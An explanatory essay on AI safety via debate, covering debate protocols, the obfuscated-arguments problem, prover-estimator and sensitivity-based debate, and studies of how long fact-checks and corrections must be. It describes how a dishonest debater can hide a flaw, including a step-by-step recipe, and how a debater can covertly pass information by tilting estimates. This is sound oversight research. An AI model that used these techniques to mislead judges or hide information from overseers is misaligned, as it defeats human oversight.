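*O(log n)* means at most some fixed multiple of log *n*. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, for example as *n*² or *n*³, with no limit on time. One such question is whether a player can force a win from a given position in Go, if the game has a limited number of turns. The "/poly" means the computer also gets a crib sheet of polynomial length, which can differ for each input length but must be the same for all inputs of that length.

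OpenAI had shown that debates of polynomial length can settle every question in PSPACE, but the judge might have to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to the judge's work. After the original debate, the claimant writes out, gate by gate, the calculation the judge would have made, and the challenger names a gate that is wrong. The judge then checks only that gate instead of reading the whole debate.

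For the reverse direction, they note that a judge who reads so few bits can look in only a polynomial number of places. One can therefore cut the debate to polynomial length without changing the verdict and write the judge's method as a table to use as the crib sheet.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, the number of bits the judge must read depends on the number of gates in the judge's calculation. For an input of *n* = 1 million bits, the bound is near 20 bits with about *n* gates, 43 with *n*² and 63 with *n*³. Their conclusion that about 20 bits is enough, however hard the question, is therefore a little optimistic. Even 63 bits is a tiny amount to read, but with *n*² gates the claimant has to write about a trillion values.

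### Who writes the long text

The proof requires the claimant, rather than the challenger, to write the long text. The claim "The number is even" is four words long, and so is the refutation, "Gate 700,000 is wrong", but the claimant also had to supply more than a million values. If the claimant could stop after the claim, the challenger would have no specific value to dispute and would have to write out all the tallies instead.

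The short refutation therefore depends on rules that make the claimant state the whole argument before the challenger replies, forbid later changes, and reject the argument if a single step fails. The debates Scott described had no such rules, so the creationist who quoted Gould could leave the weakest step unstated.

An honest claimant has to write as much as a dishonest one. In the circuit proof, the same debater always writes out the gates, whether or not their answer is true. A word limit on the claimant could therefore defeat a true answer as easily as a false one, even though the judge reads only 23 bits.

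One way to reduce the writing is halving, which replaces a million written steps with about twenty midpoints, although the judge must then read each midpoint. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also describes a form of cross-examination closer to the courtroom kind, in which a debater can question separate copies of the opponent. A debater can make such a copy by asking the same language model again with the earlier messages removed. The copy cannot tell which step is in dispute, so a liar cannot easily tailor the answer to that step. In principle, the debaters could ask for the value of a step only when they need it.

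### What the judge has to check

A gate is easy to check, but most steps in an ordinary argument are not. OpenAI imagines a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. This refutation is short, but the judge does not know what the lemma means, so the debate has to continue until the disagreement comes down to an inference that the judge can check from its logical form. The debater cannot prolong the argument by moving from one lemma to another, because they have already said which mistake came first.

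Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend their method to steps that require human judgement. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and excludes one because its methods are flawed. The model must estimate the probability that a person would agree the study is flawed, for example 75%. If the challenger disputes this estimate, human raters judge only that study, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The number of judgements needed does not grow with the length of the review, as long as small changes in the judgements cannot add up to a large change in the conclusion.

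However, that fixed number can be enormous. Suppose that shifting the probability of every judgement by one percentage point shifts the probability of the final answer by at most one point. The formula in the proof then has the judge collect about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. A more careful analysis might reduce this number greatly, since the theorem only requires it to stay fixed. But the current result describes how the work grows and can't be used to estimate how much work a real debate would take.

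The judge also has to allow for some error in the probabilities, which gives the claimant some freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can convey information about an unrelated matter by tilting each estimate too little to affect the verdict. The amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. More generally, a correct verdict does not determine which true claims the judge sees, or in what order. Having the claimant write the long text makes this problem worse, because it gives the claimant more room to slant the account. Holland and colleagues suggest also checking for tilts that persist over several rounds.

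How much a debate helps may also depend on the judge. Irving and Askell suspect that there is a threshold, though they describe this as only an intuition. They think debate corrects the mistakes of judges above it, who can follow arguments they could not have invented, but makes mistakes worse for judges below it, who accept whatever fits their existing biases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a split between judges that would fit this idea.

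### Checking and producing

The idea that refutation is easy resembles the more general thesis that "it is easier to verify a solution than to find one," which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give as their motivation in slides on their 2023 work.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), makes the same observation about many everyday tasks. Solving a sudoku takes much longer than checking a completed grid. Engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any user can soon tell whether it works. Wei thinks this matters because reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

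Wei does not think checking is always easier, and he names Brandolini's law as an exception. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. His other example is a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

These exceptions are less surprising than they look, because the two asymmetries involve different comparisons. Wei's sudoku example compares checking a solution with finding a correct one, while Brandolini's law compares refuting a statement with producing any statement, true or false. Filling a sudoku grid with random digits takes only a minute or two. The result is still easy to refute by pointing to two identical digits in the same row, because sudoku has clear rules and the whole answer is on the page, whereas the evidence for an essay's claims is usually found outside the essay.

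Some tasks are about as hard to check as to do, such as Wei's example of adding two 900-digit numbers. But if a challenger named one wrong step, the judge would have to check only a single small sum, as with the accountant's column of figures.

A challenger can also shorten the fact-checking of an essay if one false statement is enough to reject it. That rule is harsh, because a good essay may contain a wrong date. Its conclusion may still hold despite several mistakes, unlike the result of a calculation, which depends on every step. Written reasoning will not help with the diet, because that question needs an experiment.

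Wei adds that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes a mathematics competition easy to mark, and a good set of tests spares a programmer from reading all the code. Corrections benefit from preparation too. Someone has already found and published Einstein's school marks, so anyone who hears the legend again can cite them.

### Finding the wrong step

Outside mathematics, nobody has proved that a lie must have a flaw that a judge could recognise. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of why it is bad, and that a bad defeater has a defeater of its own. The essay calls this plausible but notes that good arguments might also have false defeaters that convince the judge at first. The outcome then depends on how easy it is to invent plausible lies compared with pointing out what is wrong with them.

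The essay also proposes a way of scoring debates that puts a number on this comparison. A debater gains one point for a convincing refutation but loses two if the opponent then refutes it. Ignoring later rounds, challenging a lie is worthwhile only if

*chance of convincing the judge > 2 × chance that the opponent then refutes the challenge*

Under these rules, the honest debater needs an advantage of about two to one, so it is not enough for lies to be slightly easier to refute than to defend. Even if the advantage averaged two to one, some lies would still be worth telling, because some are much easier to defend than others.

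The circuit proof gives the honest debater a much larger advantage by assuming that the challenger can always find the wrong gate. In the 2023 version, the challenger reruns the whole calculation and compares each step with what the claimant wrote. A computer can do that almost instantly for a million gates. But the theorem about PSPACE/poly covers calculations far too long for any real computer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters had realistic limits.

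Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had already proved, for more limited debaters, that the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps even if the liar can use unlimited computation. Their proof assumes that a person could check the claimant's whole argument, given enough time, and that the honest debater can accurately predict how people would judge each step. It does not cover obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither side can find with reasonable effort.

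## Whether the refuter can find the flaw

A refuter can point to a wrong step in a few words, but has to find it first. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false and that some step must therefore be wrong, but could only say that each step had a small chance of being the wrong one. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The view that lies are easy to refute assumes that such arguments are rare, or that the rules of debate can deal with them.

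### A number that neither debater can factor

The simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors besides itself, and neither of them can find one. The honest debater runs a primality test, a quick calculation that can show that a number has factors without finding them, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and makes two claims:

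- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*, apart from itself.

The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot tell which one to attack because the liar has chosen *X* so that both look equally likely. A debater who could always tell would be able to keep halving the range and find a factor after about a thousand rounds.

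This lie has a short refutation. A factor has about 300 digits, and a judge with a computer could check it with a single division. The only difficulty is finding the factor. If the honest debater guesses, and exactly one of the two claims is false in each round, the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After one wrong guess, the liar is defending a true statement, which the honest debater can't refute.

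The liar can also make the honest debater's complaint in reverse, saying that the argument from *X* is sound, so the proof about the primality test must contain a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so if an opponent cannot find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one. They worry more about arguments for which nobody can give the judge such an explanation.

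### A recipe for obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano describe a general way to build these arguments:

1. Choose a sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it would support your answer if the judge accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
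4. Defend each of these two arguments in the same way.

After many repetitions, the liar either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that the answer follows easily from them. The 50% matters because the honest debater would know to attack an obviously false sub-claim.

In formal logic, a liar can hide the flaw in an argument for a false claim F by choosing a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". An "if" statement in logic is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of the liar's two claims is false, whether or not A is true. For example, if F is "Einstein failed mathematics" and A is "Canada has an even number of trees", nobody can tell which claim is false without counting the trees.

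The liar then defends "A" with the help of another uncertain statement, B, and defends "if A, then F" with the help of C. This produces four claims, of which one is false:

| A | B or C | The one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| True | C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |
| False | B is true | If B, then A |
| False | B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |

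Each further round doubles the number of claims and still leaves only one false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, and twenty produce more than a million.

The recipe asks for sub-claims an honest debater might use, because no judge would accept that the number of trees in Canada has any bearing on Einstein's marks. Such sub-claims seem easy to find in physics. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, the trick worked for every physics question they were studying, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In their examples, the only apparent way to find the mistake was to go through every sub-claim.

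### What the judge sees

Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,024 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check ten. The judge will find the false step about 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees ten correct steps, one debater who says the argument is probably sound, and another who says it contains a mistake but cannot say where. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were honest and the critic were lying.

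The judge would have to check 512 steps to have an even chance of finding the mistake. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone with the resources to check that many steps would not need the debate. Both sides could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws.

A judge can sometimes learn from what a debater fails to say. In the example of the twenty machine parts, a debater who talked about paint probably knew of no failed part. With an obfuscated argument, the judge cannot draw this kind of conclusion, because the honest debater does not know where the flaw is either. An honest debater may also be sure that an opponent would have found any flaw, but be unable to explain why, perhaps because the certainty rests on intuition from seeing many similar problems.

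A judge can't identify a dishonest argument by its length and complexity. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and each already had around thirty sub-questions when it was less than half complete. The debaters' answers to the final sub-questions were also close, and the largest disagreement was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

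The judge also cannot reject an argument because it differs from the debater's real reasons. An expert may answer a question quickly by using concepts that took years to learn, and then have to build a completely different argument for a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw. That is possible when the argument is small, or when its conclusion would survive a few mistakes.

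### Making the claimant write out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, a method Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids obfuscated arguments by making the claimant write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. It is called doubly efficient because an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less.

Under this rule the RSA liar has to show that each number in a range does not divide RSA-2048, rather than just say that the range contains no factors. There are about 10<sup>308</sup> numbers to try, so the liar can never finish writing. The proof about the primality test is short, so the honest debater can write it out in full.

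When the claimant writes everything out, the refuter can check all of it. Checking an argument of *T* steps takes at most a fixed multiple of *T* log *T* operations. A person then judges only the disputed step, such as one passage of a long legal contract.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method needs human judges only during training. When the trained model is in use, the debate still takes place, but no person judges it. Users trust the claimant's output unless the refuter points to a flaw, so they would accept any mistake the refuter missed.

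The drawback is the length of the full argument. Suppose a model answers a question in a thousand steps, each using a learned concept that would take a million steps to explain to a layperson. The claimant would then have to write a billion steps, though the model needed only a thousand to find the answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares this to asking a programmer for documentation that answers every plausible criticism of the code in advance.

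### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate lets the claimant expand only part of the argument again. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, introduced it in June 2025. The refuter, called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. A round works like this:

1. The claimant, called the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and how likely they are to be true together.
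3. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The debaters repeat this with the chosen sub-claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

If we leave out the weights that the rules attach to different rounds, the prover's score for the last step is

*score = direction × (outcome − estimate)*

The direction is +1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if the prover said "too high". The outcome is 1 if the sub-claim is true and 0 if false. In earlier rounds, the rules compare the estimator's probability with the probability implied by its next set of estimates, so the estimator also loses points for inconsistent estimates.

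Now suppose the RSA liar divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range is empty. One claim is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 90%, and adds that they cannot all be true. If the liar picks a range and says that 90% is too low, this is right nine times in ten and earns 0.1 points. One time in ten it is wrong and costs 0.9 points. On average the liar earns

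*0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0*

To do better, the liar would have to know something about where the factor is. The lie that nobody could refute in an ordinary debate now gains the liar nothing, because the liar is the one who has to find an error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do about this well on average against any prover without using much more computation than the prover. The proof constructs one by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them wherever the prover could detect a systematic error. After a limited number of corrections, the prover can't detect any more systematic errors. However, each correction requires the true answers, so nobody could follow this procedure in practice. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but training would still have to find it.

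The theorem also limits how many sub-claims a round can have. With *q* sub-claims, the bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims and more than 10<sup>89</sup> for ninety-nine. Simple arguments may need far less work, but the proof does not show that they do.

### The stability condition

A dishonest estimator can use the same defence against a correct proof. Suppose an honest prover gives a proof with ten essential steps, all correct. The dishonest estimator says that the conclusion is certainly false but that each step is 90% likely to be right. The honest estimator gave the RSA liar the same numbers, and they are consistent if exactly one step is wrong. The honest prover can pick any step and say that 90% is too low, but this earns only 0.1 points. With a hundred essential steps it would earn 0.01, and further levels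 can make the gain even smaller. Distinguishing the honest prover's gain from the liar's zero then takes an enormous number of debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover to have a stable argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. The proof with ten essential steps has *ρ* = 10, because the errors can be distributed so that one step always fails.

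The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability "only for usefulness, not safety". An honest estimator can still beat a false argument that is unstable, but a prover who knows the truth and has only unstable arguments for it will also lose. Beth Barnes made this point in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She praised the technical work, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. The difficulty in 2020 had been telling honest arguments from dishonest ones, and one could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

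There is little evidence yet about whether the method works in training. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models as prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. With a one-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover usually lost points. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not clearly improve with training either. In a sample debate, the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50% even though it had access to the passage, and the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the original claim.

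Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the rewards and the training method more than the size of the models. Their experiment is too small to show this. They updated the prover only once every five training rounds, or at most about twenty times in a hundred rounds. They also kept the debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation, so their results provide little evidence about whether the protocol prevents it.

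### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with a simpler rule. The claimant splits the claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. The refuter can then object that small errors in the sub-claims could overturn the conclusion, and if the objection is correct, the claimant loses. Otherwise the refuter picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

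Suppose both sides agree that a claim in social science is true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. The claimant says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the claimant has wrongly counted at least 17. A refuter who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding an error.

If the claimant says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error is enough to overturn it. The refuter may have to check all 50 papers to find it, so it is better to object that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

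Li and colleagues measure this with *fractional block sensitivity*, written *ρ*. In the example, *ρ* is the number of papers the claimant relies on, divided by the smallest number of errors that would overturn the conclusion. Checking one paper at random therefore finds an error with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

| What the claimant says | Errors needed to overturn it | *ρ* | Chance that one check finds an error, if the conclusion is false |
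|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 2.0 | At least 51% |
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

The general definition allows some sub-claims to matter more than others. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. *ρ* is the smallest possible total across all sub-claims under this condition. In the example with 66 papers, each paper gets a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is 66/17. The refuter picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights.

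For example, suppose a conclusion requires a document to be genuine and at least two of three witnesses to be truthful, and the claimant says that all four are reliable. A forged document would overturn the conclusion by itself, so it gets a weight of 1. Any two lying witnesses would also overturn it, so each witness gets a weight of 1/2. The refuter checks one of the four, with probabilities proportional to these weights. Since the weights total 2.5, the document is checked 40% of the time and each witness 20% of the time. If either fault is present, the refuter has at least a 40% chance of finding an error.

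The refuter can calculate the weights without knowing which sub-claims are false, because the weights depend only on how the conclusion follows from the sub-claims. Calculating them is much easier than finding the mistake in an obfuscated argument. The objection "your argument is too sensitive" is also short, and anyone who knows the rule for combining the sub-claims can check it.

The new protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, and *ρ* is the same quantity in both, but the new guarantee is stronger. Li and colleagues prove that their refuter has a known chance of catching a false answer on every question and can use the same method against every liar. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator succeeded only on average over many questions, and its best strategy depended on what the prover did.

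### The cost over several levels

To check a single paper, the debaters may have to split it into further sub-claims. If *ρ* is at most 4 at every level, each random choice has at least a one in four chance of leading from a false claim to another false claim. With three levels, the refuter reaches a false claim that the judge can recognise with a probability of at least

*1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64.*

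With *d* levels, catching a lie takes about *ρ<sup>d</sup>* debates. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, a three-level argument has 99<sup>3</sup> = 970,299 claims at the bottom, but catching a lie takes about 64 debates rather than a check of every claim. In the worst case, 64 debates give a 63% chance of catching the liar, and 293 debates give a 99% chance.

The reduction in debates is smaller for fragile arguments. If the claimant relies on 50 papers out of 99 at each of three levels, the refuter needs 50<sup>3</sup>, or 125,000, debates. Even sturdy arguments require many debates when they are deep, since ten levels with *ρ* = 4 require about a million.

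This is also why the RSA liar cannot avoid the limit on *ρ* by repeatedly halving the range. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but the liar needs about a thousand levels to reach a single number that the judge can test. In a debate with three levels, the liar would have to divide the range into small enough pieces in three steps, and each step would have far too many essential sub-claims.

The figure of 64 may be optimistic for real research, because one bad step is often enough to invalidate a paper, whereas a field can withstand a few bad papers. If a paper needs twenty steps to be correct, *ρ* is 20 at that level, and the refuter would have to either lose most debates about it or object to an argument that might be sound.

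### Why better rules may not help

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. In such a protocol, the debaters can learn how a person would answer a question, but cannot examine how the person arrives at the answer.

The idea is easiest to see with the 66 papers. Suppose a checker has some method for choosing one paper to read. A liar who knows the method can hide the 17 errors in the papers that the checker is least likely to choose, so the checker finds one with a probability of at most 17/66. Reading *m* papers raises this to at most *m* × 17/66. Hiding errors in the same way at every level gives the general bound. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, whether or not the conclusion is true, a checker must ask at least

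*(1 − 2*δ*) × ρ<sup>d</sup>*

questions. For *ρ* = 4, three levels and 90% reliability, this is 52 questions, which is close to the 64 debates in the example.

The bound counts both the questions a person answers and those the refuter answers by predicting what a person would say. It therefore does not contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge may need only one human answer but the refuter has to go through all 970,299 claims. The bound also applies to only one way of splitting up the argument, so a claimant who finds a more robust way can reduce the number of questions. It assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different, since an argument in which the same question appeared 99 times would need only one answer.

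A protocol could avoid the bound by using more information about how answers are related. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a single query is enough in some cases where answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a formula regular enough that errors in one place show up in others. One can put a database into this form, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that the usual mathematical methods would work for human judgement, because those methods would essentially require reading the code behind a person's decisions. A more modest hope is that the refuter could exploit the claimant's own limitations, but Li and colleagues do not say how.

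Chen and colleagues also show that a refuter is not always needed. If the result of a calculation stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change, a verifier can question the claimant directly and check a few answers at random. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier may have to check all of them, and no method of this kind works for every such calculation. So how well an argument tolerates errors can matter more than whether anyone argues against it.

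One suggestion is to make tasks more reliable by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judgements but does not help with a proof that has one false step, because the proof still fails however many people read that step correctly.

### Honest arguments that are fragile

These results show that a refuter can expose a false argument with little effort if it is short, if it rests on plenty of evidence that would survive some errors, or if the claimant can write it out in full and the refuter can check every step. The results do not cover true conclusions whose only known arguments are long and fragile.

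One reply is that people should distrust such arguments anyway. Li and colleagues say people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on uncertain human judgements and would fail if one of them changed. For example, if an argument has thirty essential steps and a judge has an independent 99% chance of being right about each, the judge will be right about all thirty only 74% of the time. At 96% per step, this falls to 29%.

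But the person making the argument may have much better reasons for believing its conclusion. The expert in Barnes and Christiano's account relies on concepts learned from experience and can be justifiably confident. The argument becomes long and fragile only when the expert has to explain it to someone who lacks those concepts, so rejecting it for being fragile loses what the expert knows. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions are like this, and suggest looking for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without making it prove every conclusion in a debate.

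Adding more arguments of the same kind does not make a mistake easier to find by checking steps at random. Suppose a claimant offers three separate proofs, each with thirty essential steps, and any one of them would be enough to establish the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, each proof must contain a mistake, but it may contain only one. In that case, a random check of a step still has only a one in thirty chance of finding a mistake.

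Mathematics may be easier to handle than other subjects, even though its proofs are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. Splitting claims this way would help if most fragile arguments are mathematical and most arguments from evidence are sturdy. A legal argument may fit neither group, since it can depend on the exact meaning of one clause, which a computer can't check and other evidence can't replace. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this division an optimistic hope, and leave open how often debaters can find stable arguments for questions outside mathematics.

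## How long a correction must be to convince people

Someone who has found the flaw in a claim still has to convince an audience, and most readers have never agreed to any rules of debate. Nobody seems to have measured how many words this takes for false claims in general, but anyone can count the words in the thousands of articles that fact-checkers publish.

### The length of published fact-checks

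*Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) collected 1,498 English-language articles in which fact-checking organisations answered false claims about the pandemic. The articles averaged 765 words, and the longest ran to 6,473. By comparison, 200 claims that professionals had checked averaged 17 words, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition to write fact-checking articles automatically.

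Dividing 765 by 17 gives a ratio of 45 to 1, which is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different collections. It falls between the 10 to 1 in Brandolini's law, which concerns effort, and Horne's 300 to 1.

A refutation needs fewer words than this suggests, because an article also cites its sources, reports who spread the claim and gives background for readers who have never heard of it. The count of 17 words is also lower than what people read, because datasets usually reduce a claim to a sentence, while the post that spread it may run to several paragraphs. In *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (2023), 99% of the claims were shorter than 379 characters, and 99% of the social media posts were shorter than 4,129, about eleven times as long. If typical posts were also eleven times as long as the claims drawn from them, the ratio would fall to about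 four to one.

Finding the flaw requires reading far more words than the article contains. Across the 200 claims, the fact-checkers cited a median of six documents per claim, and the median document had 867 words. Checking a 17-word claim therefore took roughly 5,000 words of reading.

To find out how long a correction must be to convince people, researchers have to give different readers corrections of different lengths. The length of a fact-checker's article shows only how much the fact-checker chose to write.

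### A label or a reason

In 2020, the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested corrections short enough for Twitter. Some participants read a bare denial of a false claim, and others read a refutation. The claims and refutations were each at most 140 characters, or about 25 words. The refutations reduced the claims' influence on people's opinions more than the denials did, according to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*. So a useful refutation can be as short as the claim it answers, at least when one reason is enough.

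*How effective is refuting facts in short or long form*, Flynn and Li's summary of Ecker's study, suggests that when a correction only labels a claim "false", people forget the label while the claim still feels familiar, and that a reason gives them more to remember. Some people had also worried that short corrections do harm because much of their text repeats the claim. The study found no sign of this, even among people who first saw the claim in the correction.

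Explaining why a claim is false does not always make a correction more convincing. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, a review of attempts to correct false beliefs about the brain, describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues. Some participants read a myth followed by "This statement is false". Others also read an explanation averaging 56 words, with or without a picture. The four-word denial alone worked as well as the denial with an explanation, and still did a month later. The review calls this result highly puzzling. Perhaps the participants trusted the researchers and had no stake in the myths, so the denial was enough.

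The best-known evidence for longer corrections is a meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues (2017), *Debunking*, which pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. It measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers ordinarily vary:

| Effect | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Misinformation on belief | 2.41 to 3.08 |
| Debunking on belief | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Misinformation that persists after debunking | 0.75 to 1.06 |

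Corrections thus removed only part of what the misinformation had added. More detailed corrections were associated with larger debunking effects. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, one of Chan's co-authors, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation* that it is "largely ineffective" just to call a claim false or to explain the error briefly.

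The meta-analysis found a correlation across studies, which cannot establish that more detail makes a correction work better. Misinformation also persisted more in studies with detailed corrections, which would be odd if detail simply worked better. Perhaps researchers wrote longer corrections for the more stubborn falsehoods. The experiments with tweets and brain myths found that some very brief corrections work. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, makes the narrower claim that debunking works best when it includes a detailed reason.

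A correction can last even if readers forget its details. Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023), in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, ran four studies with full fact-checking articles from the 2017 presidential campaign. Readers forgot many of the details, yet a week later they still believed the rumours less than before. The articles worked much better on Americans, who knew little about French politics and had no side in it, than on the French. Flynn and Li's memory-based explanation is therefore incomplete. Some of the detail may help by convincing people, as they read, that the writer has good grounds.

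### Whether too many arguments backfire

Advice on debunking used to warn against offering too many counterarguments. The thinking was that because a myth is simple, a reader faced with a dozen counterarguments might give up and keep believing it, so three would work better than twelve.

In a 2019 study, Ecker and colleagues varied the number of counterarguments against doubtful claims and found that using more did not backfire. Flynn and Li write in *What effect does the number of counterarguments have on reducing misperceptions* that adding counterarguments in that study reduced belief further, as long as they were relevant. They add that people may resist a long list when the claim is part of their identity.

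Adding weak arguments to a strong one can make the case less convincing. *The paradox of argument strength* reports an experiment on a planned railway in which people who read one strong argument in favour gave the project an average rating of 3.75. Those who read the same argument along with three weak ones gave it 3.47, and those who read only the weak ones gave it 2.70. In an earlier experiment in the series, on a different topic, the weak arguments added to the effect of the strong one. When people do average the strength of arguments instead of adding it up, weak points hurt someone who makes a rapid series of claims as much as someone who pads a good correction.

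### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers often know a great deal about them and have heard the usual replies. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory they held and their evidence for it. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, then argued against that evidence for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In the first of the two main experiments, 27% of participants who discussed their theory with the model ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of those who discussed a neutral topic with it.

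The conversations might have succeeded because they were long. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this by changing the model's instructions, and again measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Instruction to the model | Words per conversation | Factual claims | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade, as in 2024 | 1,226 | 26.5 | 10.9 |
| Inform without trying to persuade | 1,340 | 33.4 | 11.6 |
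| Persuade as briefly as possible | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Persuade without facts or reasoning | 829 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

Halving the length of the conversations did not make them noticeably less persuasive. The model kept most of its evidence and dropped much of the friendly talk, so the short conversations had more claims per hundred words. The conversations without facts were longer than the short ones but much less persuasive, so content evidently mattered more than length.

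The experiment was too small to rule out that the brief version was slightly less persuasive than the original. After adjusting for initial belief, Costello and colleagues estimate that it was between 1.5 points worse and 6.9 points better. At 588 words, the brief version was also more than seventy times as long as a claim like "The Apollo moon landings were staged on Earth." The experiment did not test a version of fifty or a hundred words, so it doesn't show how short a correction can be and still convince people.

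A second experiment in *Just the Facts* replaced the conversation with a single message written for the participant. Belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after one on an unrelated topic. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (uncertainty range 58% to 101%). The messenger's identity seems to matter less. According to Boissin and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the method also works when participants think they are talking to a human.

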